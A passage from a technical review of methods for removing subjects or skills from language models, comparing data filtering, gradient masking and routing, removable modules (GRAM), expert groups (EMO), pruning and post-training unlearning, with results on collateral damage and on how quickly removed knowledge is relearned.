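| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
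|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| RMU, applied after training | Not given | Not given | Not given | 50 |

The filtered models beat the ordinary one on general knowledge because their whole training budget went to the remaining articles. Masking carried a 5% penalty (the paper also gives 6%). It removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did, but the weak filter kept far more. The weak filter looks like a sensible choice in this experiment, since it removed nearly all the biology knowledge that loss can measure. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering might be practical here, but argue that much larger models could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses.

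The relearning result is the strongest evidence for masking. Relearning biology after masking took 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds of the biology in the original training data, compared with 13 million after RMU. The filtered models were not trained on biology, so they provide a baseline that most relearning tests lack.

A model that is worse at everything might relearn more slowly for that reason alone. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. However, its biology loss fell faster at the start, so the deletion had probably hidden some of the knowledge without removing it.

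The paper's title uses the term "capability removal", but its targets are a language and bodies of knowledge. (A further test on military topics gave similar results.) Spanish is the closest to a skill, since a model must combine its words into new sentences. All the scores measure how well the models predict text, not whether they can complete a task.

### Removable modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models of up to five billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to each feed-forward layer, one for each subject that the developer may want to remove. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, closest to a skill, code in the less common programming language Lisp.

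On virology text, training always updates the virology module but updates the shared part of the network on only about half the batches. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module, so the shared part learns to work with or without it. The developer can later remove any combination of modules, which gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. Filtering would need a separate run for each version.

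Roland and colleagues give the most complete figures for a small model trained on children's stories, with four removable story topics. Each score is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
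| Separate adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, applied after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results are close to those of filtering in every column. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be uncertain about the text it should forget, lost nearly all its effect after retraining. Even filtering left a score of 0.78 on the removed topics, because stories about aliens use much the same language as other stories. No method should be expected to reduce a skill below the level a model can learn from the remaining data.

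Adapters are a simpler alternative, in which the developer trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small set of added weights for each subject. With complete labels, this worked about as well as GRAM in a model with 800 million weights. Unlike GRAM's modules, though, the adapters interfered with one another when several were active at once. GRAM was also much better at removing subjects when labels were missing. With labels on only half of the data, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

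As the models grew, filtered ones fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects, and so did GRAM. But Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at two and five billion weights, and GRAM's score on the subject it kept was oddly high at the largest size. They also measured only loss, and their relearning test in the larger models used only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than a determined attacker could use.

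### Groups of experts that form without labels

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) train a network that forms its own modules. EMO is a mixture-of-experts model, like the Switch Transformer in which Zhang and colleagues looked for modules. Each expert layer has 128 experts, and each token uses eight of them. The router averages its scores for the experts over a whole document, picks a pool of experts, and selects the experts for every token in the document from that pool. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router selects experts for each token independently. One expert in EMO is always active. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes.

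During training, EMO's only guide to subject matter is where one document ends and the next begins. Its experts still specialised in subjects such as health or politics, while those in an ordinary model specialised in things like prepositions. EMO has 14 billion weights, with about one billion active for any token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. The complete model scored 42.8% on MMLU and 12.0% on school word problems, while an ordinary model with the same training scored 42.4% and 13.9%.

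The team then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as mathematics or history, and tested the reduced model on that subject.

| Experts kept | Average points lost by EMO | Average points lost by the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 | About 10 |
| 12.5% | About 3 | About 15 |

This shows that a small group of experts, together with the attention layers, is nearly sufficient for a subject, but not that the group is necessary. If 32 experts can do mathematics, the other 96 may also be able to do it, just as the small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained learned two separate ways to add. Physics may also depend on the mathematics experts, so deleting them could harm both subjects.

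Wang and colleagues suggest disabling experts for gambling or biomedical knowledge as a future use, but their main experiments don't test this. A simple experiment would delete the 32 experts most used for mathematics, let the router choose among the rest, and test mathematics and every other subject. Brief retraining should follow, because Switch Transformer did almost as well without its task experts after a little more training.

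### Separating a skill during training or cutting it afterwards

Gradient routing requires control over the training in which the model learns the skill, which for most skills is pre-training, while pruning needs only the finished weights. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to parts added to already trained models with up to 32 billion weights, but they used it to remove an unwanted behaviour rather than a skill.

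Pruning also needs far fewer labels than routing. Christ and colleagues used 500 samples from each dataset to choose their mathematics weights. Routing needs labels throughout the training data, though many can be missing. Labelling a skill is also harder than labelling a subject. Wikipedia has a category for biology, but arithmetic appears in recipes, football reports and physics papers. Cloud and colleagues describe choosing which data to route for a broad capability as an open problem.

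The evidence on collateral damage doesn't settle which approach is better. Masking set the Wikipedia model's general knowledge back by the equivalent of 5% of its training. When Kum and colleagues removed coding, perplexity nearly doubled and the model lost most of its mathematical ability, but their model was about 30 times larger and their target was a real skill. Training-time separation can also harm the model before anything is removed, which matters to a developer who wants to give trusted users the complete model. With the settings in the table, the masked Wikipedia model was poor at biology even with its biology units in place, a loss equivalent to 85% of its training. Looser masking reduced this loss to 30%, and deleting the units still raised it to 88%.

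Separating a skill during training makes it harder to relearn after removal than RMU or MaxEnt does, both of which retrain a finished model without deleting units. Separation probably also has an advantage over pruning, but none of these studies ran the relearning test on a pruned model. A direct comparison would train one model with routing and one without, prune the second, and then retrain both on the same examples.

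*LACUNA* (2026) describes a related way to test methods that search for the relevant weights after training. It plants the personal details of invented people in known weights of a language model, then checks whether an unlearning method changes those weights. Planting a skill in the same way would show how often the search methods in the earlier experiments miss part of it.

The approaches can also be combined. Cloud and colleagues found that using gradient routing with RMU made forgetting more durable than either method did alone. Wybitul and Rudner found that later removal did less collateral damage in models trained to keep the subjects separate.

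For many people, removing a skill after training is still the only choice. Someone who downloads Llama can't change how Meta trained it. A developer who discovers a dangerous skill after training has no separate module for it, and may not be able to afford another training run. Removal after training is also the only choice when nobody can label the skill in the training data, although a few hundred test problems may be enough to find units that matter for it. And a scientist who wants to know where arithmetic ends up in an ordinary network has to study an ordinary network, because in a routed one the experimenter has already chosen where it goes.
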